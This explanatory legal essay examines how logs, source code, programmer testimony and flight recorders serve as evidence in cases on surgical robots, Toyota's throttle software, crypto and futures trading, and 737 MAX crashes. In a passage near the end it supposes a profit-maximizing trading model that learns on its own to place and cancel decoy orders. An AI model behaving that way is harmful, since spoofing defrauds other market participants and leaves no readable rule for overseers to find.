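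Plaintiffs have used differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the possible causes of an injury and rules them out until the most likely one remains. In *Mendoza v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the gynecologist Helen Salsbury used this method to conclude that stray current had burned Donna Mendoza's bowel. Intuitive objected that Salsbury had not considered scar tissue or a fault in another cutting instrument. The judge admitted the opinion, partly because the surgeon had noted no scar tissue on the bowel and had used the other instrument elsewhere. The surgeon's notes thus provided evidence of where the instrument was used, which a log of instrument positions could have shown more precisely.

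The Florida court, by contrast, held that differential diagnosis alone is not enough to prove causation at summary judgment. The two rulings do not directly conflict, since *Mendoza* concerned only whether a jury could hear the opinion. Intuitive's recall of the scissors model also helped the plaintiff in *Mendoza*. Alexander (2020), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, criticized the later summary judgment ruling and warned that once a company has recalled a product, courts can give too little scrutiny to whether it was defective and caused the injury. The objection is reasonable because a recall shows that some units might be dangerous, but does not prove that a particular pair of scissors leaked.

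Two better-known claims ended without any finding on what had caused the injuries. Michelle Zarick, who said that damaged insulation on the scissors had injured her during a hysterectomy, took a $30 million claim to trial in California in April 2016. Intuitive settled on confidential terms about two weeks into the trial, according to LexisNexis' *Zarick v. Intuitive Surgical Inc., et al* (2016). In February 2024, a widower alleged that the company had hidden a defect that let electricity burn his wife's small intestine, leading to her death. Law360's *Sultzer v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2024) reports that he agreed to drop the suit that July.

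### Training and warnings in *Taylor*

Patients have also blamed Intuitive for letting inexperienced surgeons use its robot. In 2008 a urologist at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci. It was the urologist's first such operation without an experienced surgeon supervising. BBL Law's *Dangerous Medical Device Manufacturers Owe Legal Duty to Warn Hospital* explains that Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had already had three operations on his lower abdomen. Intuitive's manual advised against robotic surgery on severely obese patients.

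Taylor suffered serious complications. The surgeon and the hospital settled, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant, according to Horty Springer's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017). At the 2013 trial, the jury had to decide whether the company had trained the surgeon adequately. According to LexisNexis' index of the recordings, the plaintiff's lawyer questioned Gene Nagel on video for about two hours on one day. The later complaint in *Sultzer* identified Nagel as the head of Intuitive's training program. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent.

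In February 2017 the Washington Supreme Court vacated the verdict. Intuitive had argued that warning the surgeon was enough, but Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, explained that the hospital had bought the robot and decided which doctors could use it. The court held that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, and that a new jury should judge those warnings under strict liability instead of negligence. The Robot Report noted Intuitive's objection that the hospital had received the same manual as the surgeon. That manual may have satisfied the duty, but the first jury had never been told that Intuitive had to warn the hospital.

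A later statement from Intuitive supports the court's reasoning. In February 2024, the company wrote that it trains surgeons to use its technology but cannot authorize them to operate, which is up to hospitals (Intuitive, 2024). A hospital that has to decide how much practice a surgeon needs can clearly use the manufacturer's warnings.

Disputes over warnings to the surgeon depend on manuals, training files and what the surgeon knew, so a log of instrument movements would add very little. In *Pierre*, the Florida court found Intuitive's warnings adequate, and Chen already knew that electrical instruments could burn nearby organs. In *Gates*, the California judge was less convinced that the warnings were adequate, because the surgeon knew that he might have to abandon the robot but not necessarily that it might break apart during surgery.

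### How often logs have mattered

The rulings in *Mracek*, *Gates* and *Pierre* do not mention a system log. Even a dispute over withheld evidence in a fourth case, *Brian and Michael Lebow v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Lawzilla), was about emails between the surgeon and the company. Connie Lebow had died after gallbladder surgery, and Intuitive conceded that at least one email it produced late referred to that operation. The judge refused to impose sanctions, partly because the family had never obtained an order that Intuitive could have disobeyed.

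These few rulings support the view that surgical robot cases have depended mainly on witnesses, but logs may have mattered in cases that never produced a published opinion. Drugwatch's *da Vinci Robotic Surgery Lawsuits* reports that Intuitive set aside $67 million for roughly 3,000 claims, or about $22,000 each. Few patients could have paid an engineer to decode the robot's data with that amount at stake. New claims are still at an early stage. Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed some claims over a surgical guidance robot in July 2026 but let the patient rewrite the complaint.

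### Reports to the FDA

Plaintiffs often cite the FDA's public database of adverse events, known as MAUDE. Doctors and patients can choose whether to report to it, but hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must report these too, along with malfunctions that could cause them.

The best-known study of these reports, by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues in 2016, covered 10,624 events involving surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In about 10 percent of the events, the team had to restart the robot, switch to another method or reschedule the operation. That figure is a share of reported problems, not of all operations, although *da Vinci Robotic Surgery Complications*, a page on the legal-marketing site Drugwatch, says this happened more than 10 percent "of the time". Drugwatch also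 cites two studies that measured malfunctions as a share of operations. One found a rate of 2.4 percent, and the other found an average of 1 percent.

The database cannot supply such a rate, because it does not record how many operations went well, and many problems are never reported. Publicity or a wave of lawsuits can also increase the number of reports even if the robots have not changed. Most importantly, nobody has to establish the cause before filing a report, so a death report may describe a patient who would have died in conventional surgery too.

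The *Citizen Petition* (2026), filed in February, shows how little the reports can establish. It asked the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5 over power failures during surgery. The petitioners' keyword search produced 2,435 reports, of which 928 dated from 2025 or later and 50 carried the da Vinci 5's clearance number. After reading those 50, they concluded that at least 17 involved the problem, but they could not confidently classify another 18.

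Intuitive's *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026) attributes the power outages to causes outside its robots, such as severe weather and tests of hospital generators. It does not address the petitioners' complaint that a surgical robot should be able to cope with a power interruption. The cause would still matter to an injured patient, because the hospital might share the blame.

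Some of the reports show that Intuitive consults the robot's logs after a fault, with mixed results. In one case from 2025, the system failed to restart after a power outage, so the surgeon finished without the robot, and the logs were unavailable. In another, the robot shut down while a surgeon was working around large blood vessels in a patient's chest, and the arms froze in place. Intuitive found several errors in the log but could not reproduce the fault.

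In a third, more troubling report, a surgeon said that current kept flowing for two or three seconds after they took their foot off the pedal. Intuitive confirmed two error codes, and an engineer reproduced a problem at the hospital and replaced a part. Laboratory tests on the returned part did not reproduce the reported fault, and the company had not found a root cause. The patient was unharmed. If the patient had been burned, a log of both the pedal and the current would have been far better evidence than the surgeon's memory of when they lifted their foot.

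### Recorders in the operating room

A robot's log does not capture what the staff said to each other or whether anyone inspected an instrument for damage. Some hospitals have installed recorders that can capture both. The best known is the OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto. It records sound, video of the room and the inside of the patient, and readings from the patient monitors, so that teams can study their mistakes.

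Many surgeons and nurses fear that patients' lawyers will obtain the recordings. Almost any long operation includes small lapses, and jurors who already know that the patient was injured may blame the injury on a lapse that made no difference. Staff also worry that managers will use the recordings to discipline them, or that colleagues will be less willing to speak up while a microphone is on. But a recording can also clear a surgeon who did nothing wrong.

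Hospitals have tried to reassure their staff by blurring faces, altering voices and deleting video recordings, often within about a month. State laws that protect internal reviews of medical care can also keep material out of court, as can the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The federal act does not protect a patient's medical record or information that a hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. A lawyer's access to raw video may therefore depend on why the hospital made it and where it is stored.

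If a hospital deleted recordings after a month, the evidence would be gone before most patients had spoken to a lawyer. Pierre sued almost four years after her operation. A hospital that already expects a lawsuit has to keep the recording, but it may not expect one if the injury seems to be an ordinary complication. In *Gates*, the robot had visibly broken, so the hospital would have had good reason to save a video. That video might have shown whether a member of staff broke the hand control during the operation.

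## Source code and programmers' testimony in vehicle and trading cases

A record of pedal use might have shown which instrument was live when a surgical patient was burned. But an expert usually has to read the source code, the instructions programmers write, to learn why a machine's software acted as it did. The expert can use the code to prove that a program is capable of a particular failure and to show what would trigger it, but not to prove that the trigger occurred on the day of the accident, because the same code also runs on days when nothing goes wrong.

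### The throttle software in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry sped down a highway exit ramp in Oklahoma and crashed. The crash seriously injured the driver, 76-year-old Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The Camry had sensors instead of a cable between the accelerator and the engine. They sent the pedal's position to a computer, which calculated how far to open the throttle.

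Toyota later recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick. Claims Journal (2013) reported during the trial that Bookout's car was not one of them. Her lawyers blamed the software instead. By then, Toyota had won both injury cases that had reached a jury verdict since the recalls.

Toyota regarded the code as a trade secret. The plaintiffs' experts could read it only in a guarded room in Maryland, on computers without internet access, and could not bring in phones or carry paper in or out. Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (programs built into machines), led the team. His report ran to about 800 pages and stayed confidential, so other engineers have had to judge his findings from the trial transcript and redacted slides.

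The Camry's engine computer split its work into tasks, small programs that took turns on one processor. Barr's theory concerned one he called Task X, which calculated the throttle position and did several other jobs. The operating system kept data in memory about which tasks to run, and Barr found that one flipped bit there (a 1 that should have been a 0, or the reverse) could stop a task while the rest kept going. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the other tasks would keep supplying fuel and ignition. Lifting off the accelerator would do nothing, since Task X also monitored the pedal. Some of the car's fail-safes also depended on Task X.

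Vehicle tests supported this account. In one, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the task died and the car accelerated past 90 mph. No fail-safe acted during 30 seconds of unintended acceleration. The tests also showed that if the driver already had a foot on the brake, even lightly, when the task died, the acceleration would not end until the driver took that foot off completely, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do.

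Nothing in Bookout's car could show whether a flipped bit had stopped the task. The processor's working memory lost its contents when the power went off, and the task that had supposedly stopped running was the one that would have stored many of the fault codes. The tests could not settle the question either, because the engineers had caused the failure on purpose, which showed what a flipped bit would do but not how often bits flip in ordinary driving.

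Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, a well-known cause of such crashes that also leaves no fault code. Barr told the court that she had not, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), but he could not have learned that from the code. The best evidence for it was the skid marks. They "showed that she was braking," one of her lawyers told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates vehicle defects and has worked with plaintiffs' lawyers. But Bookout had pulled the parking brake, which can lock the rear wheels whichever pedal the driver is pressing. The marks are therefore strong evidence that she was trying to stop, but weaker evidence that she was pressing the brake pedal.

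The code and the skid marks were still stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose, for illustration, that in every million such cars the software causes two crashes of this kind a year and pressing the wrong pedal causes ten. From those figures alone, the chance that software caused a given crash is 2 in 12, or 17 percent. If skid marks like Bookout's are ten times as likely when the software is at fault, the odds rise from 2:10 to 20:10. That is a 67 percent chance, enough to meet the burden of proof. The code review gave the jury most of its reason to count software among the possible causes, but it would not have been enough without the skid marks. The first of these invented figures is the least certain, because nobody knows how often Task X has stopped running in ordinary driving.

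The plaintiffs also attacked how Toyota had written its software. Philip Koopman, a specialist in safety-critical systems at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that it contained more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of the program can change. Good programmers use few of them because they let a fault in one part of a program spread to another. Having so many is a sign of carelessness and makes an undiscovered bug more plausible, but badly written code can run for years without hurting anyone.

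The jury found against Toyota on October 24, 2013. It awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard, according to a statement by Barr in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The two sides settled before the jury could set punitive damages. A dozen jurors stayed to discuss the case, and the plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies that they had clearly been ready to punish Toyota.

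An engineer who had reviewed the trial materials argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) that the theory did not withstand technical scrutiny. He disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company since that review. Barr had been working for the plaintiffs, so neither man was disinterested, and almost no one else can check their claims because the code is secret.

The code room also made experts likely to find flaws late. In a parallel federal case in California, Toyota asked the judge in August 2013 to strike Barr's report, arguing that the plaintiffs were trying to introduce a new defect theory. According to Bronstad (2013), *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony. That case never reached a jury, because Toyota began negotiating settlements with hundreds of plaintiffs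 after the Oklahoma verdict.

### What NASA had not found

NHTSA had few software specialists of its own, so it asked NASA to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration. NASA's engineers tested cars and analyzed about 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011, two years before the trial, they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous high-speed cases. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and announced that there was no electronic cause. But NASA had cautioned in its report that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that the lack of proof that it had done so did not vindicate it.

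Barr said his team had found what NASA was looking for, a malfunction that "opens the throttle without operator action" and that no fail-safe reliably detects. His team had more time than NASA and read code NASA had not seen, from a second chip that was supposed to monitor the main processor. NASA had believed that the car's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr's team found that the 2005 Camry's could not.

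Barr's and NASA's results are compatible. Barr found a flaw, which proved that a failure was possible but not that the flaw had ever caused a crash. NASA's engineers did not find such a flaw in the time they had, but this could not clear Toyota because they might have missed one.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In trading disputes, the parties seldom have to argue about what a program did, because the exchange records every order. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* was instead about what a programmer had known.

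Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that keeps a market active by constantly offering to buy and sell. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place these orders. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords for security but forgot to update that program to match, so it could no longer get prices and stopped placing orders. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) found that nobody noticed because the alert that should have reported the failure was switched off.

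Over the next six days, the orders to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin dwindled. On the night of April 19, the thin market led the exchange's software to calculate that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, first from orders at about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, then from others as high as 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m. it reached the orders of B2C2, an English trading company, at about 10 bitcoin.

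B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). At the normal rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One buyer, a firm called Pulsar, had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange did not check whether a customer could pay. The exchange's chief technical officer admitted in court that this was poor design.

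Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on terms stating that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But two computers had made these contracts, and no human knew about them until afterwards.

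### Why the courts examined the programmer

The courts looked instead at the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of the company's trading software. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned that such a program can only do what its programmer has told it to, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that nobody would accept the price except by mistake, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

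The appeal judges also considered what the programmer had learned between writing the program and the formation of the contracts. Otherwise, a trader who discovered that an exchange was malfunctioning could leave the program running and keep the profits by arguing that the code was written innocently.

Boonen explained the extreme price in his testimony. His program normally based its quotes on the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignoring very small ones. If there were no usable orders, the first step of the calculation would fail and the program would stop, which he did not want because it ran unattended. He therefore made it always add an artificial "deep price". This price had to be so favorable to B2C2 that the company "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

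Quoine's lawyers found it suspicious that Boonen had lowered this price. It had once been close to infinity and later about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 he set it at 10. Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, thought this showed that Boonen wanted the orders filled, since exchanges were more likely to reject a more extreme price. Boonen agreed that he had wanted to avoid rejection. But he said the earlier figure had applied to every currency pair, and he gave each pair its own price because B2C2 had started trading the volatile South African rand.

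Kapoor and B2C2's expert, Atkinson, had read the same code and agreed on how it calculated prices, but they disagreed about the purpose of the deep price. Atkinson called it defensive programming, a standard way to keep software running in unexpected conditions. Kapoor accepted that this was partly true but pointed out that the protection was lopsided. In his simulation, a minimum order size blocked the program's very low offer to buy ether, while nothing limited how much bitcoin B2C2 could receive for selling it. The trial judge considered these technical points but held that Kapoor could not testify about what Boonen had intended, because that was for the court to infer from all the evidence.

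B2C2 had also changed its own code on April 13, the day of Quoine's password error. Kapoor suspected the change had made the program quote more often to exploit the thinning market, but he had not been able to review the altered code and admitted he could not be certain. Boonen said it was a routine adjustment to manage B2C2's holdings. Atkinson's analysis of the trading data persuaded the judge that the change was not intended to exploit the thinning market. A dated copy of every version of the program would have been much more direct evidence.

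The trial judge concluded that Boonen had been opportunistic but not sinister. He had wanted B2C2 to profit if something extraordinary happened, without thinking in detail about what that might be. In February 2020 the appeal judges upheld the finding of breach of contract by four to one. They added that both sides' programs had worked as designed. The buyers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but this was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

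This kind of evidence depends heavily on the programmer's honesty. Boonen testified more than two years after he chose the price, and his company stood to gain a great deal. His account was credible largely because it fitted the other evidence, including that the code needed some price to work from and that there was no sign he knew about Quoine's fault.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the Singapore appeal, thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Under that test, a programmer would have had to foresee the particular breakdown or believe that every trade at the deep price must result from a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew about that night's events would have thought. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them do not agree to accept the results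 of an obvious malfunction.

Mance relied on an email that the trial judge had not mentioned. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 had written to Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He took this as proof that B2C2 had recognized the error as soon as a human saw it. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew after the contracts were made. They thought it even helped him, because a man who had set a trap would not have reacted that way.

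Mance's test is easier to apply because it requires only market records and evidence of how traders behave. Nobody has to read the code or reconstruct what a programmer was thinking years earlier. But the test leaves it uncertain whether a completed trade will stand. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have let courts refuse to undo a contract if undoing it would harm an innocent third party. The majority objected that the traders had chosen to do business without a final human check and had not bargained for a right to one.

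The majority tied its approach to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for an artificial intelligence that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

### A programmer who testified against his client

Unlike Boonen, who was defending his own company, the programmer Jeremiah Park testified for the prosecution in a US criminal case. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, had commissioned two programs from Park and made $1.4 million with them in about ten weeks in 2011. Prosecutors charged Coscia with fraud and with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts them.

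*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, describes one of Coscia's trades in copper futures. He wanted to sell five contracts above the market price. His program placed large buy orders at rising prices just below his own, which made demand appear to grow, and he sold the five. The program then did the reverse so that he could buy five back more cheaply, placing sell orders for 184 contracts and immediately canceling them. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second.

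Canceling an order is legal, and Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. His record was still unusual. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08 percent of his large ones were. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent for other high-frequency traders.

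Park could explain this pattern. Coscia had asked him for a program that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The program canceled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once someone accepted part of them, or once the small order was filled. A trader who really wanted to buy 50 contracts would have no reason to cancel as soon as someone started selling them. When investigators asked Coscia why the small orders had no similar safeguard, he answered that it was "just how it was programmed".

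The jury convicted Coscia, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction, holding that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing but that the combination did. At oral argument, Judge Kenneth Ripple had pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

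The cancellation rules in Coscia's programs would produce a particular pattern, and the prosecutors had exchange data that showed it repeatedly. Bookout's lawyers had Barr's finding that the Camry could fail in a certain way, but no record that her car had done so.

Other programmers may be less willing to testify than Park was, because they could face charges themselves. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

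### Order records and synchronized clocks

Financial regulators have made the records used in cases like Coscia's more precise. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, took effect in January 2018. Its technical rules required firms with high-frequency trading programs to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of universal time. Firms had to identify in their order records the algorithm responsible for a decision. They also had to record every material change to their trading software, including what it altered, when they made it, and who made and approved it. Most of the questions about B2C2's change on April 13 could have been answered from such a record, although the rules did not apply to a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore.

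The US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, after the sudden market crash of May 2010. The trail records each order for shares or listed options from its origin, through any changes, until someone cancels or accepts it. Its limit on how far brokers' clocks may be off is looser, at 50 milliseconds. It does not cover futures, so it would not have contained Coscia's copper trades.

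The European limit of 100 microseconds is 10,000 times stricter than the one-second tolerance for cars with automated lane-keeping. Trading investigators need that precision because programs respond to one another within milliseconds, and investigators must know which order came first to tell which program reacted to the other. Crash investigators do not need it, because a car at 62 mph moves only about a tenth of an inch in 100 microseconds.

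The exchange also keeps its own copy of the orders, so a trader cannot destroy the only record, whereas a carmaker is often the only party that can read its crash logs. An exchange's records are less independent when the exchange itself is at fault, as Quoine was. Even a complete and accurate order record does not show what a program was meant to do, which is why Park's testimony was so valuable.

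### When nobody wrote the rule

An English case came close to testing this kind of evidence on a system that had learned from data. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to run an account for a company called VWM. *AI-powered investments*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that VWM wanted a fund that would trade without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. An AI system on a supercomputer was to generate all the trading signals. The account lost more than $20 million. Tyndaris sued for unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what the system could do.

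The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether Tyndaris had tested the system enough or could explain how it worked. VWM's choice to claim misrepresentation was sensible because such a case depends mainly on what people said and knew. VWM would not necessarily have had to show why the system had made any particular trade.

Source code is much less informative about a system that learns. It describes how the model trains and runs, but the model's behavior also depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that an automatic process has adjusted to fit examples or get a higher score. An expert could read all the code for a car's vision model without finding an instruction about trailers or overhead signs. A review like Barr's could still find bugs that crash the conventional software around the model or corrupt its memory, but it would not explain why the model had mistaken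 one object for another.

A case like Coscia's would also be harder to prove if the trader had asked for a program that maximizes profit, and the program had learned by trial and error to place large orders and cancel them. The order records could look the same as Coscia's, but there would be no cancellation rules to read, and nobody would remember a request for a decoy. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the trader had noticed what the program was doing and wanted it to continue.

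Many trained models always give the same output for the same input if engineers fix their settings, so they would meet part of the Singapore court's definition of "deterministic". The word therefore does not reliably separate them from older systems. But the court also relied on the fact that a person had programmed the response, and the developers of a trained model do not choose its response to each situation. If a court asked what they had expected the model to do in a market with no orders, they might truthfully say that they never knew.

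Developers can still testify about the decisions they made, such as which data they used, what the training process rewarded and which failed tests they ignored. Their testimony could be strong evidence of negligence, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did on a particular occasion. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because its explanation can be wrong.

Part of the majority's approach in *Quoine* would work as well for a trained model as for B2C2's program. A company that learns of a model's dangerous behavior and leaves the model running has the relevant knowledge, even if none of its employees wrote the rule behind that behavior. Lord Mance's test would need no adjustment because it does not depend on what a programmer knew.

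## Flight recorders and official accident reports

Unlike Jean Bookout's Camry, airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash, a fire or years on the seabed. After a serious accident, a government agency reads them and publishes a report on the cause. The agency's purpose is to prevent future accidents, and countries disagree about whether courts may use its conclusions to decide who should pay damages.

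### What the recorders store and who reads them

An airliner normally has two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder continuously stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, acceleration and the positions of the pilots' controls. US rules require 88 kinds of measurement in newer airliners, and many aircraft record more than a thousand. The recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours, so it usually covers several earlier flights.

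The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' speech, radio calls, alarms and the click of switches. Most have kept only the last two hours of audio, recording over anything older. Europe already requires 25 hours in new large airliners, and the United States is moving to the same requirement. Investigators need both recorders because the flight data can show that a pilot pulled back on the controls but seldom why, and the pilots' conversation sometimes explains it.

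Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an accident happens runs the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part. A country without a suitable laboratory can send the recorders abroad, as Ethiopia did in 2019, when French investigators read the recorders from a crashed Boeing. Unlike Tesla with the Key Largo snapshot, the aircraft manufacturer does not control the data, though its engineers usually help interpret it.

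Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame. The Court of Appeal's *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014) describes how Britain put this into law. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) can summon witnesses and seize recordings, but hardly ever has to because people cooperate readily. In return, the law generally keeps witness statements, medical details and cockpit voice recordings confidential, since a witness who expects their words to be used in a lawsuit has good reason to say less.

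Investigators and courts also answer different questions. Investigators can recommend fixing a hazard that probably made no difference in the accident, and they often list several contributing factors without deciding whether the accident would have happened without any particular one. A court has to decide that, as well as whether somebody breached a legal duty.

### The American ban on the board's conclusions

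Section 1154 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies this ban only to the report that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The statute does not exclude factual accident reports, which are separate documents that set out what investigators measured and observed.

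A jury could therefore learn from a factual report that a sensor gave an impossible reading, but not that the board considered the reading a cause of the crash. The plaintiff would have to hire an expert to draw that conclusion from the same data, and the judge would have to admit the expert's testimony under Rule 702.

Similar limits apply to the investigators. They may testify about what they found firsthand if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere, but only in a deposition or in written answers, never in court, and they may not give opinions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, Congress wanted to keep the board out of lawsuits and prevent it from unduly influencing them, and the board wanted its staff to spend their time on investigations. The separation of fact from opinion is imperfect, though, and the regulation states that factual reports may contain conclusions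 about which staff cannot testify.

The board may not release a cockpit voice recording to the public, although the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A party that wants the recording must persuade a judge, who first listens to it in private, that the party cannot have a fair trial without it. Even if the judge agrees, the recording stays under seal. These restrictions cover only voice and video, so a plaintiff can seek the flight data through ordinary discovery.

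The American system favors manufacturers in one respect. A company whose product was involved can join the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, pass information to its own engineers for safety purposes before the public sees it, and propose a probable cause to the board. Injured people and their lawyers cannot join. Courts partly correct for this by excluding the board's conclusions from evidence, so the manufacturer cannot show a jury a favorable finding it helped shape. But the exclusion also prevents plaintiffs from using findings against the manufacturer, which come from the best-equipped and least partisan investigator in the case.

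The statute also covers accidents that don't involve aircraft. When the NTSB decides what caused the Katy crash, the jury in a damages suit will not be allowed to hear its conclusion, although the pedal data could still be admitted as evidence.

### *Rogers v Hoyle* and the English approach

English courts admit the whole accident report. *Rogers v Hoyle*, decided by the High Court of Justice in 2013, arose from the crash of a 1940 Tiger Moth biplane in Dorset in May 2011, which killed a passenger, Orlando Rogers. His family said that the pilot, Scott Hoyle, had tried to fly a loop too low and without enough training. Hoyle, who survived, said that he had not been attempting a loop and that the rudder pedals had jammed.

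The aircraft had no automation, and the only flight log came from a GPS unit that recorded its position and altitude every 1 to 13 seconds. The aircraft could fly much of a loop between readings 13 seconds apart, so the AAIB combined the log with wreckage, weather data and eyewitness accounts, including one from a witness who saw the aircraft reach the top of a loop and then spin. It also put someone of Rogers's build in the front seat, with a similar jacket and camera, to test whether the camera could have obstructed the controls.

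Hoyle argued that the report should be excluded under the rule from the 1943 case *Hollington v Hewthorn*, which bars one court from using another's findings as evidence. Mr Justice Leggatt answered that the rule exists because judges must decide on the evidence presented in their own courts. Accident inspectors, by contrast, examine the wreckage themselves and draw on technical knowledge and earlier crashes. Their conclusions are expert opinions, and he thought it would be "foolish and blinkered" to ignore them.

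Leggatt gave statements in the report different weight depending on whether they required expertise. A finding that ground marks showed the aircraft rotating to the right depends on expertise, so it deserves weight. An inference from what bystanders said they saw deserves no more weight than their accounts, because a judge can evaluate those as well as the report's writers can. Hoyle complained that the report named none of its witnesses and did not disclose the evidence its writers had discarded. Leggatt treated these complaints as matters of weight too.

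In March 2014, the English Court of Appeal upheld the admissibility of accident investigation reports. The Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association had warned that people would be less frank with investigators if reports became evidence, according to *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) by HFW, a law firm that represented the association. The judges replied that lawyers had long used the published reports to build cases without apparent harm to the work of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. They added that many claimants could not afford their own investigation.

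That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because investigators might not know what a witness had left out. Parliament has taken the worry more seriously for marine accidents, where much of a report is inadmissible in a dispute about blame unless a court decides otherwise. The English approach is also safer than it would be in an American courtroom, because a judge sitting without a jury has to explain in writing how much weight the report received. An American jury gives no reasons, so nobody could tell whether it had simply deferred to the government's experts. The English appeal court also stressed that nothing in the report was conclusive or shifted the burden of proof.

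### The 737 MAX recorders

The flight recorders from two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed in detail how the software behaved. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was supposed to act when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became so steep that the wing might lose lift. MCAS then pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Each aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. If a pilot tilted the stabilizer back with the electric switches, MCAS could act again after five seconds.

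Seconds after the Ethiopian flight took off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed at about 15. The left reading was physically absurd for an airliner climbing normally, but MCAS still gave four nose-down commands. The first two moved the stabilizer, and the pilots partly reversed them. The third did not move it. Because the data recorder stored the command and the stabilizer's position separately, investigators could tell that the pilots had cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The voice recorder had also captured the first officer calling for this. Almost three minutes later the motor was working again, presumably because the pilots had restored power when they could not turn the stabilizer by hand at that speed. The fourth command then began the final dive.

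The Key Largo log could not show whether the braking software had sent a command that had no effect or had never sent one. The Ethiopian flight recorder stored both the aircraft software's output and the mechanical result, which made it possible to tell whether a command had been sent and whether it had worked.

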